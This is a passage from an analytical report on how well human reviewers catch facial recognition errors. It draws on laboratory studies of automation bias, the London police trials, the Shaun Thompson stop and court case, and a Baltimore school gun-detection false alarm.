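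The third group saw no wrong labels in the first 140 pairs, and for the first 70 the screen also showed whether each answer was correct. In the last 70 pairs, which included wrong labels, the students' accuracy on different-person pairs was 39 points lower with a wrong label than with a right one. That figure depends on one wrongly labelled pair per student, or 30 answers in all. But across both kinds of pair, this group made significantly more errors on wrong labels than the group that tried to ignore the labels, which suggests that a run of correct labels makes the next wrong one harder to catch.

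Overall, the students were more accurate with the labels than without them, and more accurate than the labels alone. By the published averages, they were right on about 79% of the pairs that had an answer attached and 74% of the unresolved ones, while the labels were right 75% of the time. This was possible because the researchers assigned the wrong labels without regard to difficulty, so some fell on faces that people could easily tell apart, whereas a real algorithm's false positives are mostly close lookalikes.

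#### Readiness or ability

Fysh and Bindemann thought the labels might draw attention away from the faces and so make them harder to tell apart. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this idea on 343 volunteers, who each rated 12 difficult pairs on paper, half of which showed the same person. One group saw no labels, another saw labels that supposedly came from a computer, and the third saw labels that supposedly came from another person. Each pair was labelled "same" for half of the volunteers who saw labels and "different" for the other half, so the labels carried no information.

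| Label | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The criterion measures how readily people say "same". It uses the same function z as d′:

*c* = −½ × [z(true positive rate) + z(false positive rate)].

A reviewer with no preference has a criterion of 0, and a positive number means she leans towards "different". For the pairs labelled "same", the criterion is −½ × (0.58 − 0.67), or about 0.05.

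The labels reliably moved the criterion, but the differences in d′ were within the margin of error. Howard and colleagues concluded that the volunteers could tell the faces apart as well as before, but needed less likeness to say "same". The evidence that they needed less likeness is good, but the evidence that their ability was unchanged is weaker, because d′ was slightly lower for the pairs labelled "same" and the experiment could have missed a modest loss.

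The change was also fairly small, with the average rating moving by 0.39 of a point on a seven-point scale. Howard and colleagues call the effect a full step, but that applies to the middle of the scale, where a label could turn "I am not sure" into "I am somewhat certain this is the same person". Volunteers' overall accuracy stayed between 73% and 75% with or without labels, much better than the labels themselves, which were right half the time.

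The source of the label made almost no difference. People accepted 8 or 9 percentage points more of the different-person pairs as matches when the pairs were labelled "same" instead of "different", whether they thought the label came from a computer or a person. Yet 18% of those asked said they didn't trust other people to identify someone, compared with 8% for computers. So "automation bias" may be too narrow a name for the problem. When an investigator receives a match that an operator has already accepted, the operator's label reinforces the computer's, which makes the investigator's check less independent, though the Home Office counts it as a separate safeguard.

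### Harder images and warnings about errors

Barragan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 people and added drawn-on surgical masks to one face in some of the pairs. The labels moved the criterion by 0.21 without masks, almost the same as in the earlier study, and by 0.45 with masks. People accepted 33% of the different-person pairs as the same person when the label said "same" and 13% when it said "different". Masks reduced accuracy from about 80% to between 63% and 70%, but people felt just as confident. A grainy picture from a shop camera may well have the same effect, since it also gives the reviewer less detail to compare.

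The researchers then warned a further 334 people that the algorithm was right only 65% or 95% of the time, and showed them the masked pairs with labels that were right half the time. The labels now moved the criterion by only 0.16 and 0.25. Barragan and colleagues recommended making reviewers aware that algorithms make errors.

The figures for false positives are less encouraging. When the algorithm labelled different-person pairs "same", people accepted 33% of them as matches without a warning, 32% after reading that the algorithm was 95% accurate, and 29% after reading that it was 65% accurate. The gap between the two labels narrowed mainly because people with a warning accepted more of the pairs labelled "different", and police reviewers never see pairs with that label. Such a warning might therefore do little to help an operator catch a false match.

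### Working with an accurate algorithm

Labels that are wrong half the time don't realistically simulate modern face recognition. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, used a real algorithm's answers but made a few of them wrong, mostly for pairs of faces on which the algorithm's decision had been closest. Participants judged 84 pairs alone and then another 84 with the algorithm's answers. A control group judged both sets without help.

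In the first of five experiments, the simulated system was right on 97.6% of the pairs, and the researchers told participants so. Their accuracy rose from 75% to 83%, while the control group's stayed at 75%. Anyone who accepted every answer from the system would have scored 97.6%. At 83%, the average person made about 14 mistakes and the system made two, so at least 12 of the 14 came from overruling a correct answer.

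People also accepted the system's wrong answers. When it labelled a different-person pair "same", accuracy on that pair fell about 15 points from its level without the label, compared with a drop of about 3 points in the control group. This figure is rough because it comes from only two pairs.

Carragher and Hancock expected people to do better if the algorithm's errors were obvious. In their last experiment, one version of the system made mistakes only on face pairs that people judged correctly more than 89% of the time. Participants still often failed to correct these errors, and they overruled many of the system's correct answers. This seriously weakens the argument that people will catch an algorithm's obvious mistakes.

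A system that was right only 55% of the time didn't make people less accurate, even when the researchers had told them only that it was right on "most" pairs. People seemed to notice that its answers were poor and gave them little weight.

#### Trust

Carragher and colleagues later asked whether people who trust the system use it better. Each of 160 people judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with help from a system that was right on 95% of them. Average accuracy rose from 82% alone to 91% with the system. The 130 people who said they trusted the system improved by a median of 10 percentage points, and the 30 who didn't by about 6.

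People who trusted the system caught fewer of its errors. Each participant saw two wrong answers, one for a same-person pair and one for a different-person pair. Those who trusted the system accepted 47% of the wrong answers, and those who didn't accepted about a third. When people judged the same kinds of pair without the system's answer, they got about 22% wrong. The difference between those who trusted the system and those who didn't was only just significant, and the researchers hadn't planned to test it. It makes sense, though, because someone who accepts the system's answers more often will also accept more of its wrong ones.

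A minority improved on the system, as defenders of human review hope people will. Of the 160, 37 scored above its 95%, including 15 who got every pair right. Another 37 equalled the system, eight of them by accepting every answer and eight by correcting both errors but overruling two correct answers. Since one pair was worth 2.5 percentage points, luck probably helped some of the high scorers. But people who reached 95% or more had averaged 86% on their own, against 79% for the rest.

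### Giving up a correct answer

A reviewer who accepts a false match may not have noticed that the faces differ, or may have noticed and deferred to the software. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, used a design that separates the two. Their 129 participants saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds and gave an answer. They then saw the answer of a system that was right on 92.3% of the pairs, and could change their own answer without seeing the photographs again.

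Seeing the system's answer raised average accuracy from 65% to 79%. Participants switched from a wrong answer to the system's right one 1,513 times, and from a right answer to the system's wrong one 138 times. On the pairs the system got wrong, correct answers fell by about 45% at two and five seconds and by 31% at ten seconds. So people who had first answered such a pair correctly kept their answer only about 55% to 70% of the time. This roughly measures people's willingness to disagree with the system, which is the second condition for correcting an error.

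Participants were easier to sway when they were unsure. On the pairs the system got wrong, they switched to its answer 33% of the time if they had started with a guess, and 7% of the time if they had been "definitely" sure. Their confidence was generally a reasonable guide to their accuracy, so deferring when unsure was sensible. But people tend to be unsure about close lookalikes, so their review is a weak safeguard against the system's errors on those pairs.

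Hua and colleagues expected people in a hurry to accept more of the system's errors. Hurried participants did accept more, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since each person saw only two wrong answers at each speed.

### The pair against the person and the algorithm

| Experiment | People alone | Algorithm alone | People with its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fysh and Bindemann, checking the labels | 74% | 75% | 79% |
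| Howard and colleagues, computer labels | 75% | 50% | 73% |
| Barragan and colleagues, no masks | 77% | 50% | 80% |
| Carragher and Hancock, accurate system | 75% | 98% | 83% |
| Carragher and Hancock, poor system | 74% | 55% | 74% |
| Carragher and colleagues, trust study | 82% | 95% | 91% |
| Hua and colleagues | 65% | 92% | 79% |

An accurate algorithm improved people's answers in every experiment that used one, but on average people with its help never matched the algorithm alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar pattern across many fields in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. People working with an AI system generally did better than people alone, but on average did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. These losses appeared mainly in decision tasks. The combination tended to outperform both when people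 were better than the system, and to do worse than the system alone when the system was better. Comparing faces is a decision task at which the algorithm is usually better, so the laboratory results are roughly what one would expect from the meta-analysis.

All these comparisons count an accepted false match and a rejected true match as equally bad. If review is meant to protect innocent people, a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy could still be worth having if they reject more of the false matches.

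### Why people miss rare errors

*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes research by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed 25% of the different-person pairs when these made up half of the test, and nearly 50% when they made up only 10%. Other researchers have found the same effect in professionals.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should lean towards the more common answer. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, the best criterion is

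*c* = ln(share of wrong matches ÷ share of correct matches) ÷ d′.

Suppose a reviewer receives 10,000 matches and 1,000 of them are wrong. Suppose also that her d′ is 1.24, the figure for Edakoth's untrained volunteers on the closest lookalikes they saw.

| Reviewer's approach | Wrong matches accepted | Correct matches rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lean (*c* = 0) | 268 | 2,409 | 2,677 |
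| Fewest mistakes (*c* = −1.77) | 875 | 75 | 950 |
| Accepts everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The reviewer who makes the fewest mistakes accepts almost 88% of the wrong matches. She does hardly better than someone who accepts every match, though not out of laziness. The reviewer who favours neither accepting nor rejecting makes nearly three times as many mistakes, but stops 732 wrong matches instead of 125. Her approach becomes the best one if accepting a wrong match is nine times as bad as rejecting a correct one. Police forces would have to tell reviewers to weigh the two mistakes roughly this way, because a reviewer who only tries to be right as often as possible will drift towards accepting everything.

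Real people don't follow the formula exactly, and boredom probably adds to the problem. To test how people use an excellent algorithm when mismatches are rare, Mueller and colleagues showed Londoners 160 pairs of male faces, 16 of which showed different people. Participants judged each pair alone and then again with the algorithm's answer, which was always right. One group of 54 saw its similarity score, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The researchers had told everyone that the algorithm was more than 99.9% accurate on earlier tests, yet none of the 110 participants followed it on every pair, which would have given them a perfect score.

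The two groups could tell the faces apart equally well, but the group without scores leaned further towards "match" and missed more of the different-person pairs. That group's first answers, given before seeing the algorithm's verdict on a pair, also leaned more towards "match" as the session went on. A separate group of 111 people who never saw an algorithm's answer leaned about as far, so the lean seems to come largely from the mix of pairs, and the scores seem to have reduced it. People who saw scores changed their confidence less when the algorithm's score was close to its threshold, while people who didn't see them gave a borderline match as much weight as a clear one.

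Since the algorithm made no errors, the experiment can't show how people would treat a wrong match with a high score, which a very close lookalike can produce. The same habit that makes a reviewer cautious about a borderline score would probably make her less careful with a high one.

### Ranked lists and confidence scores

The reviewer of a database search also sees which candidate the software ranks first. The best-known evidence on the effect of ranking comes from fingerprints. Police software compares a print from a crime scene with a database and lists the most similar prints in order. Dror and colleagues (2012) shuffled these lists before giving them to examiners. As Stewart and Kukucka recount in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, the examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and were more likely to call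 it a match, whether or not it was one.

The participants in the fingerprint study were professional examiners, whereas nearly all of the face experiments used volunteers. The ranking no longer carried any information, so the examiners were responding only to a print's position in the list. Candidate lists of faces work in much the same way, but the effect may be larger or smaller for faces.

Stewart and Kukucka tested whether confidence scores affect how people compare faces, using 149 online volunteers. They took a picture of a suspect from a real investigation and found three lookalikes on the internet, who were presumably innocent. They randomly assigned the lookalikes "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Volunteers rated the face scored 98 as most similar to the suspect, at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the face scored 90 and 3.2 for the face scored 84.

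The scores didn't affect whom people identified. Choices were split almost evenly among the three faces, at 35%, 32% and 34%. A greater concern for police is that 110 of the 149 volunteers chose somebody. Only 37 said that none of the three was the man in the picture, which was presumably the right answer. People may have assumed that one of the faces had to be right because the software had returned them, but the experiment had no group without that cue to test this.

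In a second task, each candidate came with a random biographical detail. Volunteers most often wrongly picked the man said to have convictions for similar crimes. Seeing a candidate's criminal record while comparing faces may therefore make the likeness more convincing to a reviewer. These results are only suggestive, because each task used one set of three faces and most volunteers did badly when tested on their memory of basic facts about the candidates.

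### What might help

One remedy is to have the reviewer give her own answer before she sees the algorithm's. Participants in Hua's and Mueller's experiments did this, and Hua's still gave up many correct answers afterwards. Neither experiment compared this order with showing the algorithm's answer from the start, so neither shows how much answering first helps. Keeping a record of the first answer may be more useful. If a reviewer says "different" before she sees the score and "same" afterwards, her supervisor can tell from the record that the identification depends partly on the software.

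Judging first is also harder to arrange in police work than in a laboratory. Even with the score hidden, the reviewer knows that the software has reported the pair as a possible match. To keep her from knowing, a force would have to mix in pairs that the software had rejected.

The experiments by Phillips and his colleagues provide much better evidence for averaging independent judgements. Mueller and colleagues cite a reanalysis of Carragher and Hancock's data. It found that people who saw the algorithm's answer combined it with their own judgement about as well as some of the least efficient methods would. A computer can combine the two judgements better than a reviewer can in her head. But if a lookalike scores far above the threshold, the software's rating could outweigh the reviewer's doubts in an average. A force that mainly wants to avoid wrongful arrests might do better to have the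 reviewer work independently and require that she and the algorithm agree.

Some fingerprint examiners have proposed removing the scores and shuffling the list. Dror's experiment supports shuffling because it shows that position matters, but it didn't test whether examiners make fewer false identifications when they know the list is shuffled. Shuffling would also make reviewers slower to find a true match that the software had ranked first. Mueller's results are a reason to keep the scores, because seeing them made people more careful about borderline matches. A force could try to get both benefits by showing a shuffled list first and revealing the scores after the reviewer has recorded her answer, but this hasn't been tested.

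The evidence for inserting known errors is mostly indirect. Papesh and Goldinger's participants missed about half as many wrong faces when wrong faces were common. Fysh and Bindemann's third group, which had gone through 140 pairs without a wrong label, did badly when wrong labels appeared. Both results suggest that regular practice with false matches would keep reviewers alert. But to make half of the matches wrong in the example above, a force would have to add 8,000 known lookalikes to the algorithm's 10,000 matches. Reviewers would have much more work and would reject many more of the correct matches. Adding fewer lookalikes would reduce both problems and still let the force measure each reviewer's detection rate, even if it did little to change her tendency to accept matches.

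More time helps people judge the pairs more accurately, at least up to a point. Hua found that people's first answers were right on average for about 63% of the pairs after two seconds and 68% after ten. After they saw the algorithm's answer, the difference in accuracy between two and ten seconds shrank from about five percentage points to two. Ten seconds is still very little time, and forensic examiners who can take months do far better on their own. It is less clear whether extra time makes people more willing to disagree with the algorithm when it is wrong, because the difference Hua found could be due to chance.

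Police could also choose reviewers for their ability to work with an algorithm. In the trust study, 15 people got every pair right, which suggests that some people are good at it, but the researchers tested them only once. People who trusted that study's system gained more from it, but general trust in AI doesn't seem to be a reliable guide, since Mueller and colleagues found no link between it and the benefit people got from the algorithm. A better selection test would show candidates the software's own false positives along with its answers, then repeat the test on another day to see whether the same people still catch the errors.

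## What police do with live alerts

When police accept a false match from a live camera, they stop the wrong person in the street, whereas a volunteer who accepts one in an experiment only gives a wrong answer. Police also have very little time to decide, because the person flagged is still walking.

In the London trials of 2018 and 2019, cameras sent pictures to a control room, usually in a police van. The threshold for an alert was 0.55. Operators in the control room decided "on the balance of probability" whether to believe each alert. If they did, they radioed a description to nearby officers, who looked for the person, stopped them and asked for identification. Anyone without a document could give fingerprints on a mobile scanner. If someone refused, officers could arrest them and check their identity at a police station.

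Police can therefore catch a false positive in the van or during the stop. If they catch it in the van, the innocent person never knows. The identity check is usually more reliable, but by then police have already stopped the person because of the algorithm's mistake.

### What happened to 42 alerts

Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, recorded what officers did with each alert at six deployments. They sat in the control rooms, talked to officers on the street and attended the briefings. The system produced 46 alerts, but they left out four, mostly because the alert came before officers were in place to respond.

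| Deployment | Alerts | Rejected | Lost in the crowd | Wrong person stopped | Right person stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, June and July 2018 (two days) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

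Officers accepted 26 of the 42 alerts. They stopped 22 people, 14 of whom had been misidentified, and the other four disappeared into the crowd. If all 16 rejections were right, human review caught about half of the algorithm's errors. The share was 53% (16 of 30) if the four who disappeared were all on the watchlist, and 47% (16 of 34) if none of them was.

Review also raised the share of matches that were correct. Before review, between 19% and 29% of the alerts were correct, again depending on whether the four people who got away had been correctly matched. Among the alerts that officers accepted, between 31% and 46% were correct, a relative increase of about 60%. Even 46% is below the officers' own standard, "on the balance of probability", which means that a match is more likely than not to be correct.

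The operators seem to have improved. They accepted the first seven alerts, six of which were wrong, and first rejected one almost halfway through the third deployment. From then on they rejected 16 of 35, with a detection rate of between 57% and 67%. Fussey and Murray saw the operators grow more confident in their own judgement. The briefings may have mattered too. In June 2018 an officer told colleagues that the technology was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system", and such claims became less common later. But the watchlists, locations and support teams also changed between deployments, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from experience.

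Some of the rejections were easy. In two cases the system had matched a man with a woman, and in another it had matched two people of different ethnicities. Reviewers caught these obvious errors, as defenders of human review would expect.

### A presumption to intervene

Fussey and Murray concluded that officers had a "presumption to intervene". At the last deployment, the operators in the van had a policy of stopping the person when they disagreed about a match. At other times they radioed a description before they had decided, so that officers wouldn't lose sight of the person. Each time, officers tried to stop the person described.

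Much of the pressure on operators was practical. In Stratford, officers stood so close to the cameras that a matched person reached them within seconds. Standing further away would have given the operators more time but made it easier to lose the person. In Soho on 17 December, the radio and the tablets failed, so an operator ran out of the van and stopped the wrong man. A calmer look at the two pictures afterwards showed important differences. Boredom may also have played a part. At the second Stratford deployment, the system produced one alert in ten hours, and the operators accepted it although it was wrong.

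In Romford, street officers carried phones that received each alert at the same moment as the van. The police intended this as a second check, since an officer who could see both the photograph and the person might notice a mistake the operators had missed. Street officers never rejected a match that the van had accepted. But on at least five occasions on 14 February 2019, they chose to stop someone while the operators were undecided or against it, and three of the five were the wrong person. The phones also displayed possible matches that scored below the van's threshold, so street officers could act on weaker matches.

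One of the three was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street, where an identity check showed that he wasn't the person on the watchlist. The operators had also decided that the match wasn't credible, but only after the stop had begun. One of the researchers watched the stop and described the boy as visibly distressed.

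However, waiting for the operators to review alerts carefully would probably have caused police to miss two of the eight correct matches. On the same day in Romford, operators rejected a match, but street officers stopped the person anyway, and it was the right person, whom they arrested. In Soho on 18 December, operators were starting to conclude that a man was probably too different in age from the watchlist photograph, but a colleague had already left the van to stop him, and he was also wanted.

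This makes it less likely that all 16 other rejections were right, since nobody checked those people's identities. If two of those 16 people were on the watchlist, the detection rate falls to between 44% and 50%.

Two of the eight correct matches were also flawed because the watchlist was out of date. The courts had already dealt with the offences that had put these people on it, which officers could not have discovered by comparing faces. Officers let one of them go and arrested the other for a lesser offence.

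### "Assisted" recognition

South Wales Police ran the other large British trial, which a team from Cardiff University evaluated. Two of that team, Davies and Innes, later combined their evidence with Fussey's from London in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*. The three argued that the technology should be called "assisted" rather than "automated" facial recognition, because the outcome depends partly on officers' judgement. But they didn't think that judgement was independent of the software. Normally an officer notices somebody and becomes suspicious, whereas with live facial recognition the software picks the person first and the officer then interprets the alert.

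Officers in the London trials showed both discretion and a presumption to intervene. They rejected some alerts, but they also used that discretion to stop people whom the operators would have left alone. A force could therefore change the number of innocent people it stops without changing the software, by moving its officers further from the camera or making them wait for the operators in the van to decide.

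Officers also used their discretion to stop people who had triggered no alert. Police made eight arrests at the first Romford deployment, and only two followed an alert. One of the others began when an officer thought a person was hiding their face from the camera. He checked the face with his phone, which matched it to someone wanted for a serious offence. Police chased two more people who had walked past the information boards and then run down a side street, and arrested them for drug offences. The operators in the van didn't help choose these people, so their review couldn't have protected anyone officers stopped this way by mistake.

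### Errors per face and errors per alert

The algorithms have become far more accurate since those trials, and the Metropolitan Police has also raised its threshold. If the trials had used today's usual threshold of 0.64 with the same software, the 37 alerts counted in Soho and Romford would have fallen to three, all of them correct. But the higher threshold would also have removed five of the eight correct matches. This is only a rough guide to current practice, because the force's later software may score the same faces differently.

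Very few of the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition alerts are now false. Jacques (2025) reports in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* that 203 deployments between September 2024 and September 2025 produced 2,077 alerts. Ten were false, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). South West Londoner reports that the share of the force's alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

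British Transport Police, by contrast, scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations between February and July 2026 and got only one alert, which was wrong, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The trial cost more than £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), published when 330,000 faces had been scanned, called the figures "laughable".

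Yet the railway system made slightly fewer errors for each face it scanned than the Metropolitan Police's did:

| Police force and period | Share of alerts that were false | False alerts per million faces |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, January to early September 2024 | 2.1% | 30 |
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | 0.5% | about 3 |
| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | 100% (one alert) | about 2 |

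The two measures differ because the share of false alerts also depends on how many wanted people walk past:

share of alerts that are false = false alerts ÷ (false alerts + correct alerts).

For every million faces scanned, the Metropolitan Police had about three false alerts and nearly 700 correct ones. If the force used the same equipment in a place where the system would find only two wanted people per million faces, there would still be about three false alerts. Three out of every five alerts would then be wrong, even though the software was just as accurate.

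At the Metropolitan Police's error rate, scanning half a million faces would produce one or two false alerts, so the single false alert at the stations doesn't suggest that the software was worse. The lack of correct alerts could mean that almost nobody on the watchlist used those stations while the cameras were on, or that the system missed them. The trial doesn't show which, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist passed without an alert.

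Police in Western Australia used the same software, NEC's NeoFace M40, in a trial that Biometric Update also describes. They scanned more than 900,000 faces and received 209 alerts, over 100 times as many per face as in the British railway trial. The Australian police reported 79 arrests in the first three months and called the trial a success. But arrests are a poor measure of accuracy, because a correct alert often doesn't lead to one. In London, 2,067 correct alerts led to 962 arrests. Some people are on the watchlist only because they have to obey court conditions, and officers who stop them may find that they are complying.

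An officer looking at an alert needs to know what share of alerts are wrong. Police usually publicise the number of false alerts per face scanned, such as the Metropolitan Police's 0.0003%. That rate is now very low, and it is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to walk past a camera. But it would look tiny for almost any system, because nearly everyone who passes a camera is not on the watchlist and triggers no alert.

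#### Who the false alerts concern

Eight of the ten people in the Metropolitan Police's false alerts were black. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* quotes the force as saying that this was a very small sample and that any imbalances were not statistically significant. The sample is small, but whether the imbalance is significant depends on the share of passers-by who were black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about 5% of the time, and less often if fewer were.

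A real imbalance could arise even if the algorithm is no worse at telling black faces apart, because a watchlist with many black faces gives black passers-by more chances to resemble someone on it. Whatever the cause, more innocent black people would face a stop.

### How many false alerts police reject now

The best available figures on recent human review come from the same few false alerts. Police didn't stop four of the ten people falsely flagged, and spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes. A later judgment, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), recorded 12 false alerts between 1 January and 10 October 2025, four of which led to no contact with the person.

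If officers rejected all four, the detection rate was 33% on the judges' count. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 65%. The rate could also be below 33%, because the judgment gives no reason for the lack of contact. Officers may have spotted the mistake, been busy, or lost the person in a crowd. So there is no good evidence that officers now catch a larger share of the algorithm's errors than they did in 2019.

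Officers may well catch a smaller share of errors now, because the errors have become harder to spot. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which also took part in the court case, calculated that watchlists averaged 15,537 faces in deployments up to May 2025. At that size, ten false alerts among three million passers-by is about one for every five billion comparisons. The strictest setting in Edakoth's experiment was one in a million, so officers today see much closer lookalikes. As in the laboratory, they probably also become less watchful when nearly every match is correct.

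Stricter review would also miss many people on the watchlist. Edakoth's volunteers rejected about 79% of the hardest false matches and a third of the true ones. If the Metropolitan Police's officers had rejected false and true matches at the same rates across 2,077 alerts, they would have spared about eight innocent people a stop and let nearly 700 people on the watchlist walk past. Trained officers with clear pictures should do better than this, but the imbalance is so large that they would have to be extremely good at telling true matches from false ones before rejecting doubtful matches was worthwhile.

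Under the Metropolitan Police's policy of September 2024, an alert must not lead automatically to a stop, but the "general expectation" is that officers will engage with the person. They shouldn't arrest, search or detain anybody on the alert alone, and should make further inquiries first. The officers on the street decide what to do about each match, with support from the operator watching the screens. In effect, the force relies mostly on a short conversation to find the mistakes.

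That can work well if the conversation is short and polite and the officer is open to persuasion. It also depends on training. When the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, audited the Metropolitan Police in 2026, it found that the force wasn't refreshing officers' training in live facial recognition and kept no official record of how many had completed it. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports these findings, along with an overall rating of "reasonable" assurance. These gaps weaken the force's assurance that trained officers review every alert.

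The force is also moving some of this work further from the street. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, staff remotely monitored cameras fixed to structures such as lampposts, while officers nearby responded to matches. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Remote operators may have a quieter place to compare two faces, but they can't check the match by looking at the person directly.

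### Shaun Thompson's stop

On 23 February 2024, police stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge after a live facial recognition system wrongly matched him with his brother. Thompson is a black Londoner who volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people away from violence. A court had issued a warrant for his brother's arrest for breaking bail conditions. The brother was on bail over an alleged serious assault on Thompson.

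Holgate and Farbey recount that the officers doubted whether Thompson was the man on the watchlist, but questioned him anyway and made him prove who he was. When he refused to give his fingerprints, the officers threatened him with arrest. They let him go after looking at police records about his brother and seeing a picture of Thompson's passport on his phone. South West Londoner reports that they held him for 30 minutes, although he had shown them several identity documents.

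The officers noticed that the match might be wrong, which is the part of human review that laboratory tests measure. But they continued the stop despite their doubt. They could have checked the brother's record before asking for fingerprints, but instead Thompson had to counter the match with his own documents. Information from outside the face match eventually settled the question, as one would expect with brothers who look alike.

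Thompson sued, together with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The force had started reviewing its policy three weeks after the stop and replaced it in September 2024. That December, it agreed to pay Thompson a settlement, and the claimants dropped the part of the case about his stop. They went on to challenge the new policy, arguing that it gave police too much freedom to choose where to put the cameras.

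This argument had worked in 2020, when the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because its policies didn't make clear enough who could go on a watchlist or where police could use the cameras. The Metropolitan Police's new policy has rules on both. It allows cameras at crime hotspots, at certain events and important sites, and where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. To find hotspots, analysts divide London into hexagons 400 metres across and score them on three years of recorded crime. A hexagon in the top quarter for its policing area can count as a hotspot.

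Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, estimated for the claimants that 47% of London could count as a hotspot, and that including access routes would raise the area open to cameras to 85%. The judges refused to admit his reports. They reasoned that a policy could cover most of London and still be lawful, as long as clear rules rather than officers' whims determined where the cameras went. They dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026.

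The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) stresses that the court was not judging the merits of facial recognition. The claimants hadn't argued that the policy was disproportionate, and the settlement had already removed Thompson's stop from the case. Page (2026) wrote in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. One of them is whether police may lawfully hold someone they already doubt is the right person. LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital* reports that the government has since announced new legislation on facial recognition.

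The Metropolitan Police presented the judgment as recognition of its strong safeguards. The judges found that the policy contains safeguards against arbitrary use, and the written rule that an alert alone shouldn't justify detention might have helped Thompson. But the judges didn't test how well officers follow that rule.

### The crisp packet in Baltimore

In October 2025, a camera system mistook a Doritos packet for a gun in Baltimore County, Maryland. Taki Allen, 16, was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice, and had put the empty packet in his pocket. Some minutes later, police arrived, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him.

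The system, Omnilert, checks images from about 7,000 school cameras for weapons and doesn't identify faces. Its alerts still go through human review before police act, and in this case the reviewers were right. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety managers and a member of the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the school's principal reported it to the police officer assigned to the school. According to The Baltimore Banner, that officer called the local police station because it was after school hours.

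The principal had also received the alert, which the school system sends to principals only for information. A spokesperson first said that the principal hadn't known the alert had been cancelled. Police responded to the false alarm at least eleven minutes after three people had correctly dismissed it.

Before the school staff saw the picture, Omnilert's monitoring team had looked at it and mistakenly "verified" it. A company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting and the way Allen held the packet made it look like a gun, and that most people would still think so. Allen said it looked like a bag of crisps after police showed him the picture. The company's reviewers may have been careless, or the picture may have been ambiguous, but the school's reviewers saw the same picture with a short video and rejected it within two minutes.

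A few weeks later, another Omnilert alert sent police to Parkville High School in the same county. WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that staff moved the students while officers searched the building and found no weapon.

Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same system but sends its alerts only to the security team. Jason Stoddard, who runs that team, said principals aren't security experts and that fewer recipients mean less confusion. His staff often send the principal a picture and ask who the student is before they involve the police. He said the county had had no false positives. This arrangement would probably have prevented what happened to Allen, because the principal would have had no alert to report. But if the security team wrongly cancels an alert about a real gun, nobody else at the school will know there was an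 alert.

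## From a database match to an arrest

Detectives who search a database for a face from last month's CCTV can take days over a match, while officers who receive a live alert have seconds to decide what to do. The detectives can also check where a suspect was at the time of the crime before they approach him, so human review ought to work better here than in the street. But when it fails, the harm is usually greater, because police arrest someone instead of asking him for identification.

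A match can go through four checks before an arrest:

1. A trained operator compares the probe image with the faces on the candidate list and passes on any that she believes show the same person.
2. An investigating officer compares the two photographs again.
3. The investigator looks for corroboration, such as phone records, fingerprints or stolen goods.
4. Someone decides whether there are sufficient grounds for an arrest. In the United States this is often a judge, who issues a warrant after reading a detective's sworn statement. In England and Wales police can usually arrest on reasonable suspicion without going to court, so the investigator's own judgement is often the final check.

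Only the third check brings in new facts, because even a judge knows only what the detective has written down.

British police call a match "intelligence", meaning it gives them a reason to investigate someone but doesn't count as evidence that the person committed the crime. This distinction protects people only if the investigator knows about it and goes on to the third check.

### What the inspectors found

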